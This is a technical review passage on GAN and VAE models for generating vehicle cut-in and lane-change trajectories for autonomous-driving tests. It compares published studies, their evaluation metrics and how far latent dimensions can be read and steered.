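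The Wasserstein distance does change in this example, falling from 3.5 to 0.1. It is the smallest average distance the generated points would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. Computing it directly is impractical for cut-in tables. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, however, it equals the largest possible difference between the average score of real points and the average score of generated points, over all scoring functions whose slope never exceeds 1.

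A Wasserstein GAN therefore replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. The losses are

critic loss = E[C(G(z))] − E[C(x)] + λ E[(‖∇C(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

generator loss = −E[C(G(z))]

The last term of the critic loss, the gradient penalty, keeps the critic's slope close to 1. Without a limit on the slope, training could increase the difference in scores indefinitely by scaling up all the critic's scores. Early Wasserstein GANs enforced the limit by clipping the critic's weights, which hampered learning. The gradient penalty instead uses the slope ‖∇C‖ at random points x̂ on straight lines between recorded and generated cut-ins, and grows with the square of the slope's deviation from 1. With λ = 10, the value in the 2025 comparison, a slope of 1.4 gives a penalty of 10 × 0.4² = 1.6. Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle also update the critic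 three times for each generator update, since the score difference approximates the Wasserstein distance only if the critic is well trained.

The Wasserstein distance also penalizes mode collapse more heavily. If half the recorded cut-ins are sharp and lie 3 units away from the gentle ones, a generator that makes only perfect gentle cut-ins is still at a distance of 1.5, because half of its output would have to move 3 units. The critic only approximates the distance, so collapse is less likely but still possible.

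### GANs that output trajectories

*Data-Driven Maneuver Modeling using Generative Adversarial Networks and Variational Autoencoder* (Krajewski, Moers and colleagues, 2018) is an early application to driving. It presents two networks for lane changes, TraGAN and TraVAE, trained on traffic filmed by a drone.

TraGAN uses the idea of InfoGAN, a GAN whose random input combines ordinary noise with a short code of, for example, two or three numbers. A further network estimates the code from the generated lane change, and training rewards the generator when the estimate is right. If the lane change does not depend on the code, the estimate can be no better than a guess. The generator therefore lowers its loss by making the code control something visible, such as how long the lane change takes. Nobody specifies in advance what the code should control. Formally, the extra reward is a lower bound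 on the mutual information between the code and the output.

TraVAE follows the β-VAE, which puts a larger weight on the KL term to encourage latent dimensions to vary independently. Chen and colleagues report that TraGAN's latent space was more intuitive and more disentangled, meaning that one dimension tended to control one property of the maneuver. Krajewski and colleagues still continued with the VAE. Their next model, BézierVAE, adds a layer to TraVAE that outputs Bézier curves, which improved both smoothness and reconstruction.

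Demetriou, Alfsvåg and colleagues (2020) counted that work's use of drone recordings as a limitation in *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories*. They also noted that MTG, the two-car VAE from 2018, had given more stable results than an InfoGAN or a β-VAE.

Håkansson and Wall had better results with a GAN designed for time series. They generated highway lane changes by the ego vehicle as sideways and forward speeds at each moment, then derived its positions and heading. They compared 1,000 generated lane changes with 1,000 recorded ones, and their GAN beat two alternatives, including a recurrent VAE, on almost every measure. They also looked up the recorded lane changes closest to the generated ones to check for copying, since a generator that only replayed its training data would do very well on most similarity measures. But they concluded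 that the method needed a lot more work before it could be of great use in testing.

### A GAN on latent vectors: the Volvo Cars study

In a 2023 journal article, Demetriou and colleagues tried both designs on cut-ins from Volvo test cars. Each row of their data holds the other car's sideways and forward position relative to the ego vehicle, recorded ten times a second. Unlike the German table, theirs includes the distance between the cars. It also mixes the cars' motions, since a shrinking gap can mean that the other car slowed down or that the ego vehicle sped up.

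The cut-ins last from 3 to 7 seconds, or 30 to 70 rows. Demetriou and colleagues grouped cut-ins of equal length into the same training batch so that they did not have to force them all to one length. Language models often pad short texts with a special empty symbol, but any pair of coordinates is a possible position, so no pair can serve as "empty". Repeating the last position would fill more than half of the shortest tables with padding and distort what the model learns.

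Their first design is a recurrent conditional GAN that outputs trajectories. The generator is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control how much of its memory it keeps. For each row of the trajectory, it receives new random numbers, its previous state and the desired length, so a tester can request a four-second cut-in. The discriminator reads the trajectory forward and backward and outputs a probability for every row. The generated trajectories all ended in the ego lane, so the network had learned to finish the maneuver in the time available.

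The second design has three parts, which Demetriou and colleagues trained one after another:

1. A recurrent autoencoder learns to compress each cut-in into a fixed-size vector and rebuild it. The decoder outputs one row at a time. During training it receives the true previous row instead of its own output, a technique called teacher forcing that Demetriou and Alfsvåg (2020), in *Generation and analysis of driving scenario trajectories for safety verification*, explain as a way to stop early errors from spoiling all the later rows.
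2. A small feed-forward network learns to estimate a cut-in's length from its latent vector. The decoder needs this number because it has to stop somewhere, and a newly generated vector has no recording from which to read the length.
3. A GAN learns to generate latent vectors. Its discriminator compares generated vectors with encoded ones and never receives a trajectory.

The GAN's task becomes easier because every vector has the same size and the decoder has already learned how rows follow one another. The compression was modest, though. For cut-ins of 3 to 7 seconds, the autoencoder's hidden state needed 64 numbers, while the shortest cut-ins contain only 60.

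The design also keeps the autoencoder's faults. If the decoder reconstructs some kind of cut-in badly, the GAN can't compensate, because its discriminator evaluates only latent vectors. The cut-ins with the largest reconstruction errors were mostly the uncommon ones in which the distance to the other car shrank. The generator can still produce vectors in gaps in the latent space, where the decoder had no training. It is a continuous function, so nearby random inputs give nearby vectors. If the encoded cut-ins form two separate clusters, some inputs must therefore produce vectors between them.

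A standard GAN with fully connected layers worked for cut-ins of 3 to 5 seconds but produced nothing meaningful for cut-ins of 3 to 7 seconds. Using a network with shortcut connections (a ResNet) barely helped. Wasserstein training with the gradient penalty produced a model that handled the full range of lengths.

### Matching and coverage

To compare the models, Demetriou and colleagues measured the distance between trajectories with dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes the time axes to find the best alignment and then adds up the remaining differences. Two similar cut-ins, one slightly slower than the other, thus count as close. They then calculated two scores for M generated and N recorded trajectories:

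matching = the average distance from each generated trajectory to its nearest recorded one

coverage = the share of recorded trajectories that are the nearest one for at least one generated trajectory

Low matching and high coverage are good. The table below shows invented distances between three generated cut-ins (G1 to G3) and three recorded ones.

| | Gentle recording | Ordinary recording | Sharp recording |
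|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| G2 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| G3 | 9 | 1 | 14 |

The nearest distances are 2, 3 and 1, so the matching score is 2. G1 and G2 are both nearest to the gentle recording and G3 is nearest to the ordinary one, so coverage is 2/3. Judged by matching alone, the generator would look excellent, but it has produced nothing like the sharp cut-in.

A third score is the smallest total distance that can be reached by pairing every generated trajectory with a different recorded one. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying all the combinations. Here the smallest total is 21: G1 with gentle (2), G2 with ordinary (5) and G3 with sharp (14). Taking the closest pair first would give 22, because G3 would go with the ordinary recording and G2 with the sharp one. Two thirds of the smallest total comes from the sharp recording, which no generated cut-in resembles.

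To compute matching and coverage, Demetriou and colleagues generated four times as many trajectories as were recorded. As a baseline, they compared subsets of the real data with each other. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Set | Lengths | Matching | Coverage | One-to-one distance | One-to-one, best 75% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 3–7 s | 43.3 | 0.875 | 75.2 | 36.1 |
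| Recurrent conditional GAN | 3–7 s | 30.4 | 0.66 | 430.3 | 138.6 |
| Latent GAN | 3–5 s | 53.3 | 0.42 | 358.7 | 130.0 |
| Latent Wasserstein GAN | 3–7 s | 44.7 | 0.56 | 229.9 | 79.3 |

Even real data don't reach a coverage of 1. If each of the 4N trajectories were matched to a recorded one at random, about 98% of the recorded ones would get at least one match. The actual figure is 87.5% because unusual cut-ins are rarely the nearest neighbor of another trajectory, while a typical cut-in can take matches that would otherwise go to several similar recordings.

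The plain latent GAN covers only cut-ins of 3 to 5 seconds, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. Time-warping distances add up over time steps, which should favor shorter trajectories, but this GAN still had the worst matching and coverage.

The recurrent GAN matched the recordings better than other recordings did, which can happen when a generator leaves out unusual cases. Suppose a set of ten real cut-ins has nine ordinary ones, each at a distance of 30 from its nearest neighbor, and one unusual one at 160. Their average distance is 43, but a generator that makes only ordinary cut-ins scores 30. Demetriou and colleagues explain the result the same way, noting that the recurrent GAN's coverage was 0.66 and that its average came from the well-matched part of the data.

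The one-to-one distance reveals this because each recorded cut-in must be matched to a different generated one. The recurrent GAN was worst, at nearly six times the real baseline, and the latent Wasserstein GAN was best, at about three times. Their ranges over the five runs didn't overlap (330 to 501 against 159 to 284). Demetriou and colleagues attribute the high distances to both skewed proportions and some unrealistic samples. For the recurrent GAN, skewed proportions probably contributed more, since many unrealistic samples would also have raised its matching score. In all the models, distances rose steeply only after about 150 of the 200 pairs, and the latent Wasserstein GAN was still the best of the three on the closest 75%.

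The latent Wasserstein GAN's trajectories were also smoother. The recurrent GAN's samples were visibly noisier than the recordings, and a simulator that derives speeds and accelerations from positions magnifies the noise. Demetriou and colleagues suggest that the latent Wasserstein GAN might be preferable in practice for its smoother trajectories, despite its lower coverage. This is reasonable for a tester who wants to feed cut-ins straight into a simulator. But the decoder also smooths recorded cut-ins when it rebuilds them, so some of the smoothness may come from removing abrupt movements that real vehicles made.

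### GANs against VAEs

In 2025, Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle compared a convolutional VAE, a type of model the Volvo study did not include, with a basic GAN, a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, and TimeGAN, a GAN for time series that works in a latent space. They trained all four on a quarter of the cut-ins, about 2,000, to imitate a shortage of data, and compared the output with the full set.

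| Model | Nearest-neighbor score | One-to-one distance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.155 | 0.246 | 10 min |
| GAN | 0.253 | 0.326 | 2 h 48 min |
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.254 | 0.298 | 2 h 55 min |
| TimeGAN | 0.265 | 0.344 | 19 h 45 min |

Lower is better in every column. The nearest-neighbor score is the average distance from each generated cut-in to its nearest recorded one, plus the variance of the distances from each recorded cut-in to its nearest generated one. The variance is meant to penalize uneven coverage, but it would be zero for a generator that missed every recorded cut-in by the same amount.

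The VAE scored best on both measures, and it was the only model whose cut-ins were smooth enough to use in a simulator without further processing. The Wasserstein GAN's cut-ins covered the range of recorded ones about as well as the VAE's, as the theory would suggest, but they were the noisiest of all. Noise increases the distance from any recording, which obscures the gain in variety. The basic GAN and the Wasserstein GAN each took under 5 milliseconds to generate, compared with 11.5 for the VAE and 129 for TimeGAN.

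TimeGAN resembles the latent GAN from Volvo, except that it trains the autoencoder and the GAN partly together, with an extra loss that pulls generated latent vectors toward encoded ones. It missed some regions of the data and generated too many cut-ins in others. Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle suspect that training in the latent space made it too easy for the GAN to settle on the dominant patterns. Their version also lacked the main advantage of a latent space, which is having fewer numbers to model. Its encoder outputs ten numbers for each of the 100 rows, so the GAN had to learn the distribution of 1,000 numbers, while the original table has only 300.

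This ranking contradicts that of Håkansson and Wall, whose GAN beat a recurrent VAE and TimeGAN. In each study the researchers' own design ranked first, and people usually know best how to tune their own model, although Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle did search for good settings for all four models.

A third comparison, the 2024 Stuttgart master's thesis *Evaluation of AI methods for scenario variation*, also tested autoencoders with a GAN on their latent vectors, and a convolutional VAE performed best. When the VAE replaced a hand-built mathematical model in an existing test framework, it reproduced the features of real maneuvers more faithfully. Two comparisons on highway maneuvers therefore favor a VAE over GANs of both designs. The Volvo results suggest that Wasserstein training is the better choice for a GAN on latent vectors.

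### GANs in 2025 and 2026

Recent driving studies still use GANs, but mostly as a baseline or for a narrower job than generating test cases. The GAN that failed most checks in the 2026 physics test by Mammen and colleagues was a deliberately simple baseline. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses a GAN to predict whether a driver will change lanes to the left, change to the right or stay. The GAN was trained on 194,115 two-second samples and identified each of the three correctly at least 95% of the time, and its predictions guide a driving agent. *Physics Informed Multi-task Joint Generative Learning for Arterial Vehicle Trajectory Reconstruction* (2025) uses a GAN to help fill in incomplete trajectories on city roads by estimating where vehicles change lanes, given the traffic signals, the lanes and the safe gaps.

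One recent attempt at full trajectory generation illustrates why researchers have moved on from GANs. In *Generative Models for Vehicle Trajectory Synthesis*, a master's thesis from Turin for the academic year 2025–26, Grossi built a GAN and a transformer to generate trajectories for one car crossing a roundabout in Milan from a given entry to a given exit. Each trajectory had 120 rows of position, speed and heading. The GAN used many of the newer remedies, including a discriminator that scored generated trajectories in pairs with real ones, which should reduce mode collapse, and penalties on steep gradients, implausible motion and leaving the road. Training was still unstable. The transformer trained more steadily and kept to the physical limits better, so Grossi used it for the extension to several vehicles. This is only one student's implementation, but the GAN had these difficulties even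 though its training data came from the traffic simulator SUMO, whose rule-based cars should be easier to imitate than human drivers.

Zhou and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to October 2025, list GANs as one family of generators alongside language models, diffusion models and reinforcement learning. For lane changes, the shift to diffusion models had begun by 2023. *Transfusor* (2023) describes a transformer-based diffusion model trained on more than 7,500 lane changes from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German highways. Labels on the training data let testers request lane changes with particular properties.

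A diffusion model trains without an opposing network. It learns to remove noise that the training procedure added, so the right answer is known at every step and the loss can fall steadily. However, generation takes many steps, where a GAN needs only one. The Volvo design could also use a diffusion model in place of its GAN, because its decoder accepts latent vectors from any source.

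## What the latent dimensions encode and how far they can be steered

A decoder turns any latent vector into a maneuver, but a test engineer usually wants a particular kind, such as "a faster cut-in from the left". To get it by changing latent values, the engineer must know which ones control speed and which control the type of maneuver. The decoder must also respond predictably. If raising a value by 0.5 adds 2 m/s, raising it by 1 should add about 4 m/s, and the car should still cut in from the left.

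Ideally, the latent space would be disentangled, with each dimension controlling one property of the scenario. TraGAN's short code was an early attempt at this for lane changes. A request for a "faster" lane change is also ambiguous, because it can mean a higher forward speed or a quicker move sideways. In the guided VAE of Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, the best-documented driving model of this kind, forward speed is fairly easy to read from the latent vector, but the duration of the lane change is very hard to read.

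### The guided VAE

*Generation of Multiple Types of Driving Scenarios with Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes a predecessor, also trained on the roughly 44,600 German maneuvers. The labels for the six types give the direction of movement, so the engineer's cut-in from the left is labeled "cut-in right". An extra output layer predicted the type from the latent vector, and its errors added to the training loss. The latent vectors formed six clusters, but no single latent dimension controlled the type. The paper lists controllability among the limitations.

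The guided version, which Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Guided Latent Spaces for Controllable Multi-Scenario Generation in Autonomous Driving*, presented in a two-page abstract in March, reserves one of the ten latent dimensions for the type. Numbering starts at zero, so this is dimension 0. Each type has its own bell curve along it, with its own center, while dimensions 1 to 9 keep the standard bell curve as their prior. The loss is

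loss = reconstruction error + β × KL + w × (z₀ − c)²

where z₀ is the maneuver's value in dimension 0, c is the center for its type and w is the weight of this last term, the alignment loss. To request a type, the engineer sets dimension 0 to that type's center and draws the other nine numbers.

Mammen and colleagues encode the type in the latent space because they believe that an external label, as in a conditional VAE, can distort how often each type occurs. Correct frequencies matter for estimating how often a driving system would fail on the road, but a conditional VAE would also preserve them if the tester drew the labels at their recorded frequencies. Encoding six types on a single axis also puts them in an order, and the values between two centers decode to transitional maneuvers.

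Their fuller paper from October 2026 is inconsistent about the alignment loss. Mammen and colleagues include it in the objective and cite the clean separation of the types along dimension 0 as evidence that it works, but they list its weight as "not used" in their settings. Without it, only the KL term would pull maneuvers toward their type's center, and its weight β is 0.0001. For a maneuver 0.5 away from a center whose bell curve has standard deviation 1, the KL term adds 0.0000125 to the loss, while an alignment loss with weight 1 would add 0.25. In the March abstract, they report choosing the alignment weight by grid search, and the validation errors there match the October ones exactly. So they probably did use the alignment loss, and the "not used" entry is probably a mistake. Outsiders can't check this by retraining the model on the same data, because the manufacturer keeps the recordings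 private.

### Reading physical quantities from the latent vector

The October paper tests the model in five ways. It probes the latent vector, compares it with a simpler compression, analyzes the decoder, makes small changes to the latent numbers, and checks the physics of the output. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property from a network's internal numbers while the network stays fixed.

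Mammen and colleagues calculated twelve physical quantities for each maneuver. Nine are the parameters of their three-phase model, and the other three (end speed, total speed change and average sideways speed) follow from those nine. The lane change starts when the car has covered 5% of its sideways shift and ends at 95%. They then trained two probes for each quantity, a linear one that computes a weighted sum of the ten latent numbers and a small neural network that can also capture nonlinear relationships.

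The score is R², the share of a quantity's variation that the probe predicts on data it was not trained on. Probes given random vectors instead of latent vectors scored about zero. The last two columns of the table below give the best score a probe reached using a single number, either one dimension of the VAE's latent vector or one principal component.

| Quantity | Linear probe | Neural probe | Best VAE dimension | Best principal component |
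|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start position | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.76 (dimension 0) | 0.68 |
| End position | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 (dimension 9) | 0.52 |
| Start speed | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.76 (dimension 5) | 0.71 |
| End speed | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.74 (dimension 5) | 0.72 |
| Speed change | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.50 (dimension 4) | 0.77 |
| Average sideways speed | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.59 (dimension 0) | 0.65 |
| Acceleration during lane change | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.33 (dimension 4) | 0.52 |
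| Acceleration before | 0.20 | 0.63 | below 0.16 | below 0.16 |
| Acceleration after | 0.24 | 0.50 | below 0.16 | below 0.16 |
| Duration before | 0.10 | 0.50 | below 0.16 | below 0.16 |
| Duration of lane change | 0.07 | 0.46 | below 0.16 | below 0.16 |
| Duration after | 0.11 | 0.66 | below 0.16 | below 0.16 |

A probe can score high on position by identifying only the lane. Suppose half the maneuvers end in the ego lane and a quarter end in each neighboring lane, 3.5 meters away, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters within each lane. A probe that always predicted the center of the correct lane would then have an R² of 0.96. The speed scores are more informative. If speeds have a standard deviation of 5 m/s, an R² of 0.94 corresponds to a typical error of 1.2 m/s.

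The linear probes can hardly predict the durations. Even the neural probe's error for the duration of the lane change is about 74% of that duration's natural spread. Mammen and colleagues suggest that the VAE encodes continuous motion, which does not divide neatly into three phases. That is plausible for the accelerations, since straight segments fit real speeds badly. But the durations are defined by the sideways movement alone, and that definition may be part of the problem. For a shift of 3.5 meters, the 5% threshold is 17.5 centimeters, and ordinary drifting within a lane can exceed that.

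The quantities also depend on each other. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) analyzes how such dependencies mislead the usual measures of disentanglement. Its example is an electric circuit, where voltage equals current times resistance and so adds no information of its own. Here, the linear probe's predicted speed change equals its predicted end speed minus its predicted start speed, so the speed-change row is not independent evidence. That row scores lower because the speed change varies much less than speed itself, so errors of the same size lower the score more.

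Joshi and colleagues also point out that R² can't distinguish a latent space with one quantity per dimension from one that mixes them all. The single-dimension scores are therefore more useful to an engineer who wants to adjust a quantity through one dimension. Dimension 5 alone accounts for about three quarters of the variation in speed, and the rest of the information is spread over other dimensions.

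### Comparison with principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data without a neural network. It finds the direction in the 300-number space along which the maneuvers vary most, then the next direction at right angles to it, and so on. If PCA exposes the physical quantities as well as the VAE does, a high probe score is not evidence that the VAE has learned anything about driving.

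The VAE's best dimension beat the best principal component for all four start and end values, but only by 0.02 to 0.11. Mammen and colleagues attribute part of this to the type label on dimension 0. PCA was clearly ahead on speed change, at 0.77 against 0.50, because speed change is the difference between two entries in the table, which a linear method recovers easily. The VAE splits speed change mainly between dimensions 4 and 6.

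The comparison uses only single dimensions. Start and end positions and start speed are also entries in the table, so a full set of principal components should recover them very well. Mammen and colleagues compared full sets for a small transformer trained on the same data, and PCA scored higher for start position (0.999 against 0.956) and for both speeds.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, explain why VAEs and PCA often give similar results. A VAE's encoder adds separate noise to each latent dimension. This noise adds the least reconstruction error when the dimensions change the output in directions at right angles to each other, as principal components do. With β at 0.0001, the encoder can make the noise very small, so this effect is probably weak in the guided VAE.

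The number of dimensions also affects these scores. Reducing it from ten to six raised the best single-dimension score for speed change from 0.50 to 0.69 but lowered the score for start speed from 0.76 to 0.54. Increasing it to twelve lowered the speed-change score to 0.33 and raised the start-speed score to 0.79. Adding dimensions therefore doesn't reliably give a designer one that controls a particular quantity.

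### Why the free dimensions have no fixed meaning

The VAE's loss does not favor giving speed its own latent dimension. Suppose one latent number, a, encodes speed and another, b, encodes the end position, and the two are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Replacing them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 gives two numbers that are also independent and standard normal, and a decoder that first reverses the mixing produces exactly the same maneuvers. But changing only the speed now requires changing both numbers.

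Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this. For any prior with independent dimensions, infinitely many completely mixed latent spaces generate the same data, so unlabeled data alone can't identify the disentangled one. They trained more than 12,000 models on image datasets, using six methods and ten latent dimensions, the same number as in the guided VAE. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels.

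Extra information in the prior can remove the ambiguity. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves that priors without such information leave the latent variables undetermined, and proposes models whose prior depends on an additional observed variable, such as a label. In the guided VAE, only dimension 0 has such a prior.

Speed is encoded in dimension 6 in the March abstract and in dimension 5 in the October paper. The validation errors are identical, so this is probably one trained model with the dimensions numbered differently. The October settings list a single random seed, so it is unknown whether another training run would again encode speed mostly in one dimension.

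Driving researchers have an advantage here because they can calculate speed from any trajectory and use it as a label. They could train the VAE several times and keep the version that separates speed best. They could also disentangle the latent space after training. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) does this for a plain autoencoder with independent component analysis, which looks for the rotation of the latent space that makes its dimensions as independent as possible. On synthetic benchmarks, this was competitive with some of the best specialized models. However, the method can't separate dimensions that follow bell curves, and most of the guided VAE's free dimensions roughly do.

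### Dimensions that depart from the prior

The exceptions are dimensions 2, 5 and 9, which have separate peaks that the KL weight of 0.0001 does little to remove. In *Generation of Realistic Cut-In Maneuvers to Support Safety Assessment*, Kayatas, Bestle and colleagues (2023) trained the original version of the model on cut-ins alone. They also found that many encoder outputs did not follow a standard normal distribution, and drew new samples from distributions fitted to each output instead.

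Dimension 5 follows the distribution of speeds, which may have several peaks because trucks and cars travel at different speeds. Dimension 9 mostly encodes the end position, and cars end up in one of a few lanes. Dimension 2 is harder to explain. None of the twelve physical quantities has a linear score above 0.03 on it, so it either encodes something that the three-phase model leaves out or relates to these quantities nonlinearly. Mammen and colleagues take several peaks as a sign that a dimension encodes structured variation, but an engineer can't tell from the peaks alone what the dimension does.

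Drawing dimension 9 independently of the maneuver type also causes a problem. A cut-in ends in the ego lane and a cut-out ends outside it, so the type determines the final lane, but the prior treats dimension 9 as unrelated to the type. If half the recorded maneuvers end outside the ego lane and a distribution is fitted to each dimension separately, about half the cut-ins drawn would get a dimension 9 value typical of some other maneuver. An external classifier confirmed the type of about 99% of maneuvers. If that also holds for newly drawn vectors, such mismatches rarely change the type, but they may still distort the path. Fitting separate distributions for each type would avoid the mismatches.

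### What happens inside the decoder

Mammen and colleagues also probed each layer of the decoder. The six types form separate clusters from the first layer on. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones, starts at 0.56, falls to 0.34 in the middle layers and ends at 0.64. Cut-throughs lie between cut-ins and cut-outs in the same direction, which makes sense because a cut-through is a cut-in followed by a cut-out.

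The scores for physical quantities also dip. A linear probe predicts start speed with an R² of 0.98 after the first layer, below zero in a middle convolutional layer, and 0.98 again at the output. But a linear probe for the entire 300-number trajectory has an R² of at least 0.99 at every layer. These results are hard to reconcile because start speed is one of the 300 numbers. Mammen and colleagues argue that the trajectory probe has more freedom because it has 300 outputs, but a linear probe uses separate weights for each output, so the extra outputs don't help it predict start speed. An R² below zero on new data usually means the probe overfitted its training data, which is more likely here than speed disappearing from the decoder and coming back.

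Mammen and colleagues suggest that changing the decoder's internal layers might steer the generated scenarios better than changing the latent vector. They did not test this, and the dip is weak evidence for it.

### Nudging the latent numbers

A probe can show that the latent vector contains a quantity, but not that changing the vector will change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that networks can carry information that later computation never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this and the reverse in a vision model that counts objects. Activations in the last layer encoded the count clearly but had no effect on the model's answer, while other activations strongly affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*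 (2026), on robot control, therefore treats steerability as a separate property and tests it by changing the activations and checking the robot's actions.

In a similar test, Mammen and colleagues start from the average latent vector, move one dimension up to three standard deviations either way, decode each point, and calculate how strongly physical quantities such as speed correlate with the size of the change. The highest correlations are 0.87 for dimension 0 (start position), 0.71 for dimension 4 (speed change), 0.87 for dimension 5 (speed) and 0.80 for dimension 9 (end position). None of the other six dimensions has a correlation above 0.39. In Li and colleagues' roundabout model, five dimensions had a distinct effect.

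But these correlations are exactly the square roots of the single-dimension probe scores (the square root of 0.76 is 0.87, and that of 0.50 is 0.71). They would be if Mammen and colleagues had calculated them from the recorded maneuvers instead of the decoded changes. A real traversal of one dimension has no random scatter, so a steady response should give a correlation close to 1, and even a response proportional to the cube of the change would give 0.92. The traversal results therefore probably repeat the probe results and provide no separate evidence that the decoder can be steered.

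The nudging test is more useful. Raising dimension 5 by 0.2 changed both start and end speed by 0.16 standard deviations. The same nudge to dimension 4 altered the change in speed by 0.14. Nudging dimension 9 changed the end position by 0.11. Nudging any of dimensions 1 to 3 or 6 to 8 had no effect above 0.1, the threshold for a practically significant change.

If speeds have a standard deviation of 5 m/s, the nudge in dimension 5 changes the speed by 0.8 m/s. If the response were linear, the engineer could make a cut-in from the left 4 m/s faster by setting dimension 0 to the center for "cut-in right" and moving dimension 5 by about 1. The nudge also shifts the end position by 0.03 standard deviations. If that standard deviation is 2.5 meters, the car that is 4 m/s faster would end up almost 0.4 meters further to one side.

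Mammen and colleagues conclude that the response is curved, so doubling a nudge does not double its effect. They fitted polynomials to the responses and report that all five of the main relationships needed degree four. This conflicts with their own method, which tries only degrees one to three and accepts a fit only if its R² is above 0.95. The degree-four fits also hardly improve on straight lines:

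| Dimension and quantity | Straight line, R² | Degree four, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 4, acceleration during lane change | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 4, speed change | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5, start speed | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 5, end speed | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 9, end position | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Most of the variation that the straight lines miss is therefore scatter rather than curvature. A degree-four curve would fit a smooth response from a single starting point almost perfectly, so the fits probably pool many different maneuvers, in which the same value in dimension 5 goes with different speeds because the other nine latent values differ.

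When Mammen and colleagues fitted each maneuver type separately, the polynomial degree fell to between one and three, depending on the type. End position needed a straight line for cut-outs to the left and a cubic for cut-throughs in both directions. For cut-ins from the left, start speed needed a quadratic and end speed a cubic. The differences suggest that one rule for all maneuvers would be inaccurate, but they report only the degrees, so it is unclear how much the curvature matters in practice.

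The engineer could also move along a mixture of dimensions, though Mammen and colleagues tested only single ones. All ten numbers together predict start speed with an R² of 0.94, against 0.76 for dimension 5 alone, so the direction that the linear probe found should control speed better. The mixture would still need its own test. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that ordinary regression probes can predict a quantity well and still point in a direction that doesn't change it in the network. The paper proposes choosing the strength of the probe's ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, by how well interventions along the probe's direction work. Mammen and colleagues fixed the penalty at 1, which has almost no effect with thousands of maneuvers. But the danger of finding such a direction is smaller in a latent space with only ten numbers than in a large network.

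An engineer can also avoid formulas. Decoding takes milliseconds, so the engineer can decode a given cut-in with a range of values in dimension 5, measure the speeds, and pick the value that gives the desired speed. For common requests, generating thousands of cut-ins and keeping the fast ones is even simpler. Either way, the resulting set no longer reflects how often fast cut-ins occur. Kayatas and colleagues warn that too many critical maneuvers would lead testers to overestimate the probability of failure.

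### A decoder built from equations

The dimensions of a latent space can have a fixed meaning if the decoder consists of equations chosen by experts. Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, built such a model, the descriptive VAE, to predict a car's next five seconds on a highway. A neural network encodes three seconds of motion of the car and up to eight neighbors into three latent numbers. The decoder then calculates the distance traveled and the sideways movement:

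x(t) = v₀t + ½at²

y(t) = s / (1 + e^(−k(t − 2.5))) − s / (1 + e^(2.5k))

Here v₀ is the current speed, a is the acceleration, s is the size of the sideways movement and k is its steepness. The latent numbers are a, s and the logarithm of k, and using the logarithm keeps k positive. Training needs no labels, because the encoder can reduce the prediction error only by outputting values that work in these equations.

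An engineer can then check a prediction without examining the whole path. Neumeier and colleagues suggest rejecting any prediction in which s is 8 or more in either direction, which is unrealistic in normal highway driving. Simple thresholds on s and k distinguished lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes with an average accuracy of 76%.

The meanings of s and k are still not fully separate. With s = 3.5, the car moves 3.45 meters sideways in five seconds when k = 2, but only 1.06 meters, almost in a straight line, when k = 0.25. The engineer has to set both numbers to get a particular lane change.

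Neumeier and colleagues used the highD drone recordings to compare their descriptive VAE with an ordinary VAE that had the same encoder but a learned decoder. For both models, 95% of the sideways errors were below about 2.85 meters, and the ordinary VAE was slightly more accurate. The descriptive VAE had 30,020 trainable parameters, while the ordinary VAE had 214,613. They also tested the equations in a plain autoencoder without the KL term. It was about as accurate as the descriptive VAE, but it recognized only 58% of lane keeping, compared with 79%, because its values for s were less accurate.

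However, the decoder can produce only the shapes its equations allow. The sideways path always moves in one direction, so the model can't represent a driver who starts a lane change and then turns back, which testers would want to include. Acceleration stays constant for five seconds, which is even cruder than the three phases that already fitted the German speeds poorly. The similar accuracy doesn't show that the equations are good enough for testing, because an error of 2.85 meters is most of a lane's width.

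The model also predicts a car's motion from recorded traffic and does not generate new scenarios. Neumeier and colleagues note that once latent numbers have a physical meaning, the prior has to match the real distribution of those quantities, but they keep the standard normal distribution. Only about 0.3% of draws from it are more than 3 units from zero, so sampling s from this prior would produce hardly any full lane changes. An engineer would have to choose s directly or fit a distribution to its real values. The equations also cover only highways, so roundabouts and intersections would need new ones. Neumeier and colleagues planned a more general decoder with more sophisticated motion equations.

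## Searching the latent space for dangerous scenarios

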